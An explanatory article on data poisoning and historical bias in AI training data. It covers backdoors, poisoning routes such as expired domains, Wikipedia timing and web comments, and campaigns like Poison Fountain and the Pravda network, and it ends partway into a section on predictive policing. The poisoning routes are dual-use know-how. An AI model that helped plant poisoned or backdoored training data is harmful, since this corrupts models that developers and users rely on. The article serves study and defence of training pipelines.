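# Data poisoning and historical bias in AI training data, and how far dataset monitoring can detect them

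## Poisoned, historically biased and unrepresentative training data

Developers build a machine-learning model, such as one that spots spam or ranks job applicants, by collecting examples rather than writing rules. A training procedure then adjusts the model until its outputs fit the examples, so misleading examples produce a misleading model. Examples can mislead because of data poisoning, which means deliberately adding or altering training data to change how the resulting model behaves. They can also mislead because of historical bias, which is unfairness in the world that training data reproduces even when its collectors sampled and measured accurately.

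Dataset monitoring means repeatedly checking a dataset's origin, integrity, make-up and labels, before training and as new data arrives. IC3's joint cybersecurity guidance, *AI Data Security* (2025), lists both poisoning and statistical bias as risks to the same data, but a check that finds one can miss the other.

### How a model learns from examples

In supervised learning, the simplest case, each training example pairs some features with a label. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) uses a lender as its running example. The features might be a past borrower's income, occupation and debt history, and the label might be whether that person repaid. The training algorithm predicts a label for each example, measures the error with a formula (the loss function), and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. After many rounds, the lender applies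 the model to people whose repayment nobody has observed yet.

Developers usually hold back some records to test the model. In the lender's case, 600 of 1,000 records go to training, 100 to choosing between versions of the model, and 300 to a final test. But those 300 come from the same source as the 600. If an unfair process produced the records, the test records contain the same unfairness as the training records, and a model that copies it scores well.

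Large language models learn mostly without labels from human annotators. They predict the next fragment of a text, and the fragment that follows serves as the label, so whoever writes a web page used in training also writes its labels.

### From web page to training set

A language model's data goes through several stages before training starts. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented language model, gives figures for one such pipeline. Collection drew on 104 snapshots from Common Crawl, an organisation that copies large parts of the web and publishes the copies. Text extraction removed the page code. Filtering then cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion by discarding spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages with too many symbols or too much repetition, and pages in languages other than English. Deduplication removed exact copies, leaving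 12.8 billion documents, and then near copies, leaving 9.8 billion. A last step trimmed long passages that recurred across pages, and the final pool held 9.7 billion documents, about one for every 26 at the start.

Other pipelines look similar. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) describes the pipelines for FineWeb and DCLM, two widely used collections of web text. The FineWeb pipeline filters pages by address, identifies their language, applies several sets of repetition and quality rules, and removes near-duplicates. DCLM adds a learned classifier that scores each page for quality.

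Dataset monitoring mostly checks the form of a text, and a fluent page that contains a planted falsehood or is full of old stereotypes has the same kind of length, vocabulary and punctuation as any other fluent page. Deduplication does help against crude poisoning, where the same text is pasted across thousands of sites, because it keeps only one copy.

The next stage is pretraining, the first, very large training run, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. Fine-tuning then adapts the model through smaller runs on narrower data, such as a collection of radiology images, or on people's judgements of which answers are better. Human labelling is very important here, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that data curation and some fine-tuning methods rely heavily on human labour.

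According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, poisoned data can enter when developers scrape pretraining data from a wide range of public sources or when they gather fine-tuning data from large numbers of people. Fine-tuning sets are far smaller, so a single bad record makes up a larger share of them.

### What poisoning aims at

Under the definition NIST uses, a data poisoning attacker controls a subset of the training data and inserts or modifies examples there. Some attackers can also falsify the labels, but many cannot. In malware detection, for instance, anyone can submit a file to a shared threat database, but antivirus tools assign the label, so an attacker can manipulate only the file. Security researchers call poisoning that leaves the labels unchanged a clean-label attack. A reviewer who checks only the labels will find nothing to correct.

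The crudest poisoning attacks aim to make a model perform worse in general. In a 2008 demonstration, researchers wrote spam full of words from legitimate mail, and a filter that learned from it began to block more legitimate mail. Targeted poisoning makes the model err on a few cases the attacker chooses, while it behaves normally on the rest. A backdoor is behaviour planted by poisoning that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Gu and colleagues published the first such attack in 2017. They added a small patch to some training images and changed those images' labels, and the classifier learned to give the attacker's label to any picture with the patch. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) classifies backdoors as targeted poisoning because both depend on specific inputs.

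Attacks with these aims differ greatly in how easy they are to notice. According to NIST, general degradation is usually easy to notice because it causes a large drop in standard measures such as accuracy. Targeted attacks barely change overall performance, which is why *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) calls them insidious. A backdoored model can pass any test whose inputs don't contain the trigger.

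### Historical, representation and label bias

Suresh and Guttag built their framework to replace the loose phrase "biased data" with seven sources of harm across the life of a model. Historical, representation and measurement bias concern the data. The other four arise later: aggregation bias (one model for groups that need different ones), learning bias (a training objective that widens gaps between groups), evaluation bias (test data that doesn't represent the eventual users) and deployment bias (using the system for a purpose it wasn't designed for).

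Historical bias, in their definition, arises "even if data is perfectly measured and sampled". Their example is word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words according to how people use them in text. Embeddings trained on a particular decade's text reflect that decade's prejudices, with "nurse" close to words for women and "engineer" close to words for men. The stereotype does not come from a sampling error, so a larger and better sample of the same text would only capture it more accurately.

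*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019), an earlier version of the framework, calls historical bias "a normative concern with the state of the world". Women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, but no count of the data can settle whether an image search for "CEO" should return 5% women. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) makes this judgement part of its definition, under which historical bias is present when a variable that matters for the task depends on a sensitive characteristic but in principle should not. Two analysts with the same data can therefore disagree about whether it is historically biased, because they can disagree about what the variable should depend on.

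Representation bias occurs when some groups are under- or over-represented in a dataset relative to the people the model will be used on. For example, about 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million labelled images, came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A classifier trained on ImageNet did worse on some categories, including "bridegroom", when the photographs came from under-sampled countries such as Pakistan or India.

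Any such comparison needs a reference population to compare the dataset's make-up with, and the right choice is not always obvious. Data that represents Boston may not represent Indianapolis, or Boston thirty years later. Even correct proportions may not be enough. Pregnant people might make up 5% of both a medical study of adults aged 18 to 40 and the patients, yet the model may still serve them badly because the data contains too few examples of them. Suresh and Guttag also count this as representation bias, though comparing percentages would not reveal it.

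Label bias is a systematic gap between the recorded label and the quality it is meant to represent, where the gap differs between groups. Suresh and Guttag treat it as part of measurement bias, because most labels are proxies. For example, courts want to know about crime but have data on arrests, and heavier policing of minority communities changes the relationship between the two there. Hinnefeld and Mammo (2018), in *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, give the example of school suspensions as a measure of misbehaviour. Studies have found that Black and Latino children are more likely than white children to be suspended for similar conduct. Deleting the race column does not fix this, because other columns carry much of the same information. American mortgage lenders, for instance, once used zip codes as a proxy for race.

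Historical bias becomes label bias when developers use past decisions as a stand-in for merit or need. For example, a personnel file may accurately record that a manager rejected an applicant, but treating "rejected" as "unsuitable" introduces an error.

Suresh and Guttag also put the distinctions in mathematical form. Let *X* and *Y* be people's true features and qualities, and *X′* and *Y′* the recorded versions. A sampling function *s* picks the people, and two measurement functions, *r* and *t*, turn *X* into *X′* and *Y* into *Y′*. Then:

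- representation bias sits in *s*, or in the choice of the population from which *s* draws;
- label bias sits in *t*;
- historical bias sits in the distribution of *X* and *Y* themselves.

Collecting more data changes only *s*. This can correct representation bias, but it leaves label bias unchanged. It helps with historical bias only if the collectors deliberately over- or under-sample so that the dataset differs from the world as it is.

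None of the seven sources is tampering. A forged record bypasses *s*, *r* and *t* because it is not drawn from a population and does not measure anyone.

### One hiring dataset, three faults

Suresh and Guttag open with an example of two colleagues. One builds a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses too many cases in women, but it improves when she adds more women's records. The other builds a model to predict candidates' suitability from CVs and human ratings. It rates women lower than men, and adding more women's records does not change this.

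A hypothetical dataset shows why, and can also illustrate poisoning. Suppose a company has 10,000 past applications, each with a CV and a label, "invited" or "rejected". It wants a model to rank new applicants, half of whom are women.

The file contains applications from 9,000 men and 1,000 women, so women make up 10% of the file but 50% of the reference population. A headcount is enough to detect this. Adding more applications from women would help, provided their labels are fair.

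*Women are present, but past managers rejected them unfairly.* The file contains 5,000 men and 5,000 women, but managers invited 30% of the men and only 15% of equally qualified women to interview. The model learns that signs that an applicant is a woman, such as a women's college or maternity leave, lower the odds of an invitation. Adding another 5,000 women's applications from the same managers would not fix this, because they would have the same 15% invitation rate. Splitting the labels by sex shows the gap, 1,500 invitations against 750, but not its cause, because a real difference in qualifications could produce the same figures. To identify the cause, the company needs evidence from outside the file, perhaps a fresh rating of the CVs by people who cannot see names or sex.

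*Someone has inserted forged records.* The file again has 5,000 men and 5,000 women, this time with fair labels, plus 20 fictitious men who all list the same obscure certificate and are all labelled "invited". The model may learn to favour anyone who lists that certificate. The women's share of the file falls only from 50% to 49.9%, too small a change to raise suspicion. Provenance, the record of where data came from and what was done to it, is more useful here because the company's recruitment system has no entries for the 20 forged applicants.

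So a headcount reveals the missing women and nothing else.

### Intent, volume and visibility

An attacker who poisons training data wants the poison to stay hidden and can adapt to whatever checks the developer runs. Historical bias needs no attacker because it results from many ordinary decisions, and usually nobody is hiding it.

Poisoned data can also make up a much smaller share of a dataset than historically biased data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Souly and colleagues that 250 poisoned documents are enough to put a backdoor into a pretrained language model. The final training mix for *Olmo 3* has 3.87 billion documents, so 250 would be about one in 15 million. For image collections, *SAGE* (2026) describes a demonstration that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale dataset by buying expired web domains.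 In the hiring file, by contrast, the managers applied their unfair standard to all 5,000 women.

Many techniques for cleaning training data assume that, as NIST puts it, poisoned examples typically differ from regular ones. These techniques can miss historical bias because it is present in the regular examples. If most managers in a dataset made unfair decisions, the fair managers' decisions would be the outliers.

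Bias can be hard to confirm even when it isn't hidden. Hinnefeld and Mammo took records on 129,993 people in the United States, each with a score from 0 to 1, and treated a score above 0.5 as a true positive label. They then planted label bias by lowering the threshold to 0.3 for white people and raising it to 0.7 for Black people. Six common fairness measures generally detected the planted bias in a version of the data where both groups had the same true rate of positive labels. In the original data, where the true rate was 54% for white people and 12% for Black people, most of the measures hardly responded to it. All six also showed substantial bias in the original data before any was planted. The experiment treats the original scores as the truth, although they were themselves a model's output, and real developers lack even that reference to compare against.

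Two rates measure a check's performance when the bad examples are known. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of contaminated examples that the check flags. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of clean examples that it flags. Neither rate is informative alone, since a check that flags every example has a detection rate of 100%.

When poisoned records are rare, a check's false alarm rate is a bigger problem than its detection rate. In the hiring file with 20 forgeries, a check with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1% flags 18 forged records and 100 genuine ones, which a clerk can sort through in an afternoon. But if 250 documents in 3.87 billion are poisoned, even a check with perfect detection and a false alarm rate of 0.1% flags about 3.9 million clean documents, and only roughly one flagged document in 15,000 is poisoned.

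With historical bias, it is hard even to define a contaminated example. If 30% was the right hiring rate in the hiring file, managers wrongly rejected 750 women. Each of the 4,250 rejections accurately records a manager's decision, and no one can tell from the file alone which 750 were wrong.

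## Measurements of how poisoned data reaches a training set

Most studies of poisoning start with bad examples already in the training set and measure the damage. They don't address whether an outsider could put them there. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do this, through expired web domains and through Wikipedia.

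### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Many image collections are published as lists of web addresses with captions, because storage costs, privacy and copyright stop the maintainers from publishing the pictures themselves. Anyone who wants to train on the collection downloads the pictures from those addresses, where they can change after the list is published. If the owner of a domain stops paying for it, someone else can buy the name and choose what people download from it after that. A check of the list alone would not detect the change, because the addresses and captions stay the same.

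Carlini and colleagues looked up the domains behind ten such collections and found that the share of images on expired domains ranged from 0.29% in the largest collection to 6.48% in the oldest. Not all of these domains were for sale, but at 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought enough of them to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images. COYO-700M took nearly a year to assemble, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

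The researchers then bought six expired domains for each collection and logged the requests, without serving any pictures. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To test whether poisoning so few images would affect a model, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen picture 60% of the time.

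The researchers looked for real attacks by searching for domains that had changed hands and whose images had also changed, and found no sign of any. In a dataset of about 3 million images, one domain matched, but its new owner was a speculator who served advertisements. None matched in LAION-400M, but about 175 million of its images had changed within five months of its release, and the researchers inspected only a few thousand of the domains hosting them. A monitor that flagged every changed image would have flagged more than 40% of LAION-400M.

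Poisoning training data through Wikipedia depends on timing. Developers train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot keeps whatever a page contained when it was copied. Because the copying follows a predictable schedule, an attacker could time an edit to enter the snapshot before anyone reverts it.

Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles in a snapshot. They made no edits themselves but used 18 months of edit history to work out how quickly edits are reverted and how accurately an outsider could predict when an article would be copied. The estimate leaves out account blocks and limits on rapid editing, which would lower it, and repeated attempts on one article, which would raise it. The figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3% across 35 other languages and was higher than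 the English figure in 22 of them.

The maintainers of six of the ten image collections now publish a fingerprint of each original picture, so that a downloader can reject a replacement. MMC4, RefinedWeb and OBELISC, three large collections released after the paper, have no such fingerprints. Wikipedia also matters less now. It supplied over 75% of the words that trained BERT, an early language model, but only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection behind Olmo 3. Common Crawl supplies 97% of Dolma 3's documents, and it has neither a trusted original to compare against nor volunteers who revert bad edits.

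### From a comment section to a training set

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, from July 2026, follows a route through ordinary web pages: the comments that strangers leave under other people's articles. The quantity of interest is the inclusion probability, the chance that text placed on a web page ends up in a finished training set. The researchers start one step earlier, with an attempt on a randomly chosen crawled page, and multiply three chances:

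*P*(included) = *P*(the page has comments) × *P*(text extraction keeps the comment) × *P*(the page passes the filters)

The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl snapshot for the code of comment systems such as WordPress, and found it on 3.4% of them. To test whether comments survive text extraction, they replaced real comments in stored copies of such pages with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, then ran the extraction. The planted text survived in 71.9% of cases.

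For the third, they ran the filters from the Olmo 3 pipeline. Rules about length, symbols and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages, the English-language filters kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what remained, so 5.5% of the pages passed all three stages.

| Step | Share that passes | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 2.4% |
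| The page passes all filters | 5.5% | 0.13% |

The filters removed most pages, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the poison. When the researchers left the original comments in place, 7.2% of pages passed, not much more than the 5.5% with planted text. One page passed every filter with a planted comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia. The researchers also had a language model revise the comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but survival didn't improve significantly. That makes sense if whether a page passes depends mainly on its other content.

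The paper compares its 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% of documents and concludes that comments could affect more data than all of Wikipedia. However, the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, while the 0.067% is a share of documents in the finished collection. Since the pipeline discards most crawled pages, an attacker who reached every comment section would have text in well over 0.13% of the finished documents.

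The 3.4% figure overstates what an attacker could reach, because it counts every page with a comment system, whether or not a stranger can post there. In a larger count in the paper's appendix, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, accepted comments without an account. For an attacker who never registers anywhere, the estimate falls to about 0.03%, which is below Wikipedia's share even before accounting for spam filters on the sites' own servers.

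The 0.13% figure is more useful for estimating an attacker's effort. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the finished set, the number that Souly and colleagues found sufficient for a backdoor. That would be a lot of work by hand, but not with spam software.

Advertisements fail as a route for poisoned text, even though anyone can pay to put words on thousands of sites at once. A site's own code contains an empty slot, which a script fills when a reader opens the page. Common Crawl's crawler saves the page without running scripts, so it saves the empty slot. The researchers found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages.

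They also loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, which runs the scripts. About three quarters of the advertising units appeared inside separate frames whose contents the browser hides from the surrounding page. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but none of it came from an advertiser; it consisted of Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray bits of code.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training, which can also remove planted text. The researchers put several kinds of poison through such a rewrite and found that it removed much of the text that looked artificial but kept most of the text that read like an opinion. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, the trigger phrase of a planted backdoor in 6.7%, and a plain claim that one company is better than its rival in 65.3%.

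All of these figures come from simulation. The researchers posted comments only to test sites on their own machines, because posting on real sites could have harmed the people who run and read them. They used only one filtering pipeline, which its developers have published in full. Large AI companies don't publish their crawlers and filters, which may work differently.

### What the planted text did to trained models

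Text that reaches the training set may still have no effect on the model. To measure this effect separately, the researchers trained models from scratch at five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They mixed a controlled amount of planted text into the pretraining data, favouring Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They then gave each model pairs of answers that differed only in which company they favoured, and recorded how often the model assigned the higher probability to the answer favouring the same company as the planted text. A model with no preference would score about 50%.

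A 1.3-billion-parameter model with 0.1% of its training text planted chose the planted favourite 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model of the same size, a gap of 19.0 points. After the researchers fine-tuned both models on ordinary chat and safety examples with no poison, the gap fell to 2.6 points.

The smallest model kept more of the preference, which fell from 18.6 points to 7.4. When the planted text had no dialogue labels, which makes it harder to filter out, the largest model's shift fell from 18.2 points to slightly below zero. With only 20 test questions for each pair of companies, a remaining gap of 2 or 3 points is hard to tell from none.

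Cutting the amount of poison a hundredfold, to 0.001% of the text, reduced the largest model's shift before fine-tuning only from 19.0 points to 11.2. This is relevant because a 37-word comment is a small part of its page, so the share of text that is poisoned is much smaller than the share of pages that are.

The test shows that an inclusion probability can't be read as a probability of harm. It doesn't show that fine-tuning cleans up poisoned models in general, because these models were far smaller than commercial ones and the test measured a mild commercial preference. Later training can easily remove such a preference, since the fine-tuning examples never involve it.

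### Poison Fountain and its Reddit community

Some website owners now deliberately send AI companies' crawlers to Poison Fountain, a web service that generates faulty code and text. The service came to public notice in January 2026. Futurism relayed an anonymous insider's claim that the people behind it work for major American AI companies. They state on their website that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", and the insider called the service a weapon.

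*Anti-AI in the Wild* collected 2,000 responses from the service in August 2026, and three of its researchers checked a sample of 322 by hand. They found at least one fault in 68% of the sample, such as broken logic, misuse of a real programming tool or an invented fact. One fluent sports report described a game played by the Fort Worth Astros, a team that does not exist.

They then ran the output through published filtering pipelines. A pipeline for source code passed 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from public repositories. Filtering reduced the share of faulty documents only from 66.5% to 65.2%, so it did little to select against errors.

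For prose, DCLM's pipeline passed 0.1%, FineWeb's passed 13.0%, and the pipeline for C4, another widely used web collection, passed 50.8%. Most of the removals came from one rule about words without letters, which removes genuine technical manuals even more often. This spread is also a reason for caution about the 5.5% in the comment study, because different filters could change it by a large factor.

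Little of the service's output has reached Common Crawl so far. The six monthly crawls from January to June 2026 captured it 14 times, always from the developer's own address. The researchers also checked an independent site that had joined the project and found no record of it in the archive. Ten of the 14 captured documents were code, and all ten passed the code filters. But the code collection draws on public repositories, not web pages, so someone would first have to upload the faulty code to a repository.

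Poison Fountain generates a new document for every request, so a list of known bad texts would not catch new ones. The researchers traced its pages by provenance, using the web addresses in the crawl records.

They did find one page from a related tool, Nepenthes, in the released training set FineWeb. Nepenthes is a "tarpit", a program that wastes crawlers' time by trapping them in an endless maze of generated pages. The page was among more than 443 million documents from two crawls. Poison Fountain could not have appeared there because that release of FineWeb stops in June 2025, months before the service started.

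The community around Poison Fountain is small and depends heavily on one person. The developer opened a Reddit forum in February 2026, wrote 53.6% of its posts, and announced 11 new versions of the generator by June. Claims that the poison works appear in 39.5% of the threads, and doubts that it works appear in 16.3%. Across the 25 Reddit communities in the study, data poisoning accounted for only 151 of 3,312 actions against AI. Image cloaking, in which artists alter their pictures so that a model learns the wrong thing from them, was far more common.

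The researchers trained no model on Poison Fountain's output, so its effect on a model is unknown. The 250-document result is a poor guide to that effect because those documents were all designed to produce the same response to the same trigger, while Poison Fountain's errors are scattered over many subjects.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and influencers. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* reports that it had about 150 sites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Researchers who follow the network suspect the sites exist mainly for machines to read, and call the tactic "LLM grooming".

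*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), reports 37 articles from the Pravda network's English-language site in Common Crawl in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Each monthly crawl holds about 2 billion pages, and an archived page still has to pass a developer's filters to enter a training set. If the Pravda pages were kept at the average rate in the Olmo 3 pipeline, one page in 26, about 1,500 would remain. The true number could be higher, because filters tend to keep fluent prose such as news articles, or lower, because the network copies so much text that deduplication would remove many of its pages.

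In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi reports about 30 propaganda documents per million in the high-quality part of Nvidia's Nemotron dataset, against 2 per million in the low-quality part, which suggests that filters favour propaganda. This is one person's count, published in a personal newsletter, so it deserves less weight than the other measurements.

DFRLab also tested whether a model had learned from archived propaganda. It gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, the opening of an article and checked whether the model continued with the original wording. The model continued a January 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT almost word for word. The article repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times in 2023.

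The same test failed for Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites. It also failed for articles from Glassbridge, a network of pro-Chinese sites. Those sites load their text with scripts, so Common Crawl saved empty pages, as it does with advertisements.

The test couldn't work for the Pravda network because Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023, before most of the network's articles existed. DFRLab nevertheless expects the material to "almost certainly skew" future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. Its evidence doesn't establish this, because the RT result shows only that a model can memorise an often-copied article, not that it will adopt the article's view when someone asks about Ukraine. A failed test also doesn't prove that a text was absent from the training data, since a model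 can learn from a page without being able to recite it.

### Live search and training

Much of the alarm about Pravda is based on answers from chatbots that search the web. These chatbots fetch pages when a user asks a question and add the text to the model's input. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so if the operator blocks the site that published a falsehood, the chatbot should stop repeating it. If the model learned the falsehood in training, it is stored in the parameters, and blocking the site afterwards won't remove it.

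People often confuse poisoned training data with false web pages that chatbots find by searching. In a February 2026 post, *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the security writer Schneier quoted a journalist who had spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Everything on the page was invented, but leading chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours. Pretraining takes far longer than that, so despite the post's title, the chatbots almost certainly found the page by searching.

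The best-known figure about Pravda has the same problem. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of their answers. But according to Meduza (2025), NewsGuard wrote that the network infiltrated the chatbots' "retrieved data", which suggests that the claims reached them through search more than through training.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. They asked four chatbots in Britain and Switzerland 13 questions based on Kremlin claims, repeating them to collect 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported the false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, often while warning that the claim was unverified. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for using obscure questions designed to get around safety filters, and for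 counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

Almost all the Pravda citations came in reply to very narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. Alyukov and colleagues therefore attribute them to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, so that a search finds only unreliable ones. This explains their results well, but it doesn't rule out that the network intended to influence chatbots. Publishing on those subjects would be the best way to do so, and they concede that people can create data voids artificially. Their test used chatbots connected to search engines, so it cannot show what the models had learned in training.

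Search results can change a model's answers without any training. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) gave models articles from different countries' state media along with questions about disputed territories. The answers shifted towards the claims of the country whose media the model had received, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners.

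Effects on training are harder to isolate, because outsiders rarely know what data a commercial model was trained on. Bias is also hard to measure because, as the think tank FDD (2026) notes, it has no universal standard and depends on context. FDD therefore counted the sources that chatbots cite. Nobody has yet shown that Poison Fountain or the Pravda network changed a trained model's answers.

The evidence is better for state media in general. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training collection derived from Common Crawl, for long passages shared with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, and in up to 24% of the documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions.

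They then gave Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had been trained on little Chinese text, extra pretraining on scripted articles, followed by ordinary fine-tuning in English. After 6,400 articles, nearly 80% of its answers to questions in Chinese about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's answers. Extra pretraining on other Chinese text shifted the answers in the same direction, but less strongly.

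Unlike most of the preference for Boeing or Pfizer, this effect survived fine-tuning, possibly because the fine-tuning was in English and the questions were in Chinese. The experiment also concentrated its articles late in training, whereas a real pretraining run would scatter them among billions of other documents.

Results from commercial models are consistent with this. The models could complete between 3% and 10% of distinctive state-media phrases, and human raters found their Chinese answers about China more favourable than their English ones in 75.3% of comparisons. Chinese text that the state did not influence could account for part of that difference, and Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of their studies is decisive on its own. They describe the mechanism as similar to poisoning but not requiring intent. A state newspaper written for domestic readers may influence a model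 by accident, which would not be poisoning.

The amount of state media found in a dataset depends on the search method. Li and colleagues matched pages in FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart against a list of known outlets' web addresses. State media made up 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but 7.8% of Belarusian pages and 17.8% of Uyghur ones. Among English state-media pages, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the late rise occurred because independent public broadcasters had begun to block crawlers, which made the mix more one-sided without anyone adding propaganda.

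Checking documents against a list of web addresses finds only what the outlets publish on their own sites. Of the Chinese documents that Waight and colleagues matched by wording, only 12% came from a known government or news domain. The rest had been copied elsewhere on the web.

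## Case studies of models trained on biased records

In the best-documented cases of models trained on biased records, researchers needed data from outside the training set to find the bias. They compared the model's output, or the records themselves, with a separate measure such as blood tests, a health survey or a census.

### Amazon's hiring tool

In 2014 Amazon began building software to pick out promising job applicants. Dastin (2018) reports in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* that a team in Edinburgh created 500 models, each for a particular job and location. The team trained the models on résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, from which they learned to recognise about 50,000 terms. The tool gave candidates between one and five stars.

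Amazon trained a recruiting tool on genuine résumés, most of which came from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the tool's ratings of candidates for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.

Amazon edited the programs to treat these terms neutrally, but thousands of other terms could still carry information about an applicant's sex. The models gave little weight to common skills such as programming languages, since a skill that most applicants list does little to distinguish between them. One source told Dastin that the models instead favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Dastin doesn't say whether this began before or after the edit, but treating "women's" neutrally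 would not have prevented it.

Goodman explains in *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, that software looking for résumés like those in its training data will almost certainly reproduce the make-up of the existing workforce.

Dastin doesn't specify what label the models predicted, for example whether Amazon had hired the applicant, so the cause of the models' bias could have been representation bias, label bias or both.

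The case is also weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Dastin relied on five anonymous sources, who said the tool often recommended unqualified people and produced almost random results. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. It told Dastin that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

### A health-care algorithm that predicted costs

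Much stronger evidence comes from American health care, where hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had unusually full access to data on one widely used product, including its inputs, its scores, the label it predicted and the patients' later outcomes.

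The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict their total medical costs in the following year. Hospitals treated this prediction as a measure of how much care the patient needed. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of risk automatically qualified for the programme, and doctors considered whether to enrol their other patients above the 55th.

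The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. Black and white patients with the same risk score had almost the same healthcare costs. At the median score, care averaged $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. A developer who checked the algorithm's predictions against recorded costs, the label it was trained to predict, would have found little wrong.

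Obermeyer and colleagues also compared the scores with diagnoses and laboratory results. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score.

The two results are consistent because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and doctors' treatment of Black patients. Insurance claims recorded the lower spending correctly, so, as the researchers put it, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".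 The historical bias was unequal access to care, and it became label bias when the developer used cost as a stand-in for illness.

To estimate the effect on patients, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the white and Black patients at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of patients who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

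They then trained three new models on the same hospital's data, changing only the label. The results below are for the 3% of patients each model ranked as highest risk.

| Label the model predicted | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
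| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of costs nearly doubled the Black share of the group. It also made the model somewhat worse at identifying patients with high costs and better at identifying ill patients.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. Training on a new label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758, without any new patients or features.

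Doctors' review corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients had been picked at random from those with the same scores.

The outside measure can itself undercount illness, because a doctor has to see a patient to diagnose a chronic condition. Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits than white patients, although they were sicker. If some of their illnesses went undiagnosed, the true gap was larger than the one the researchers measured.

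### Predictive policing

Predictive policing software uses past incidents to suggest where to send patrols. The records cover only incidents the police know about, but the software treats them as a measure of crime. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) tested how well police records match actual crime in Oakland, California.

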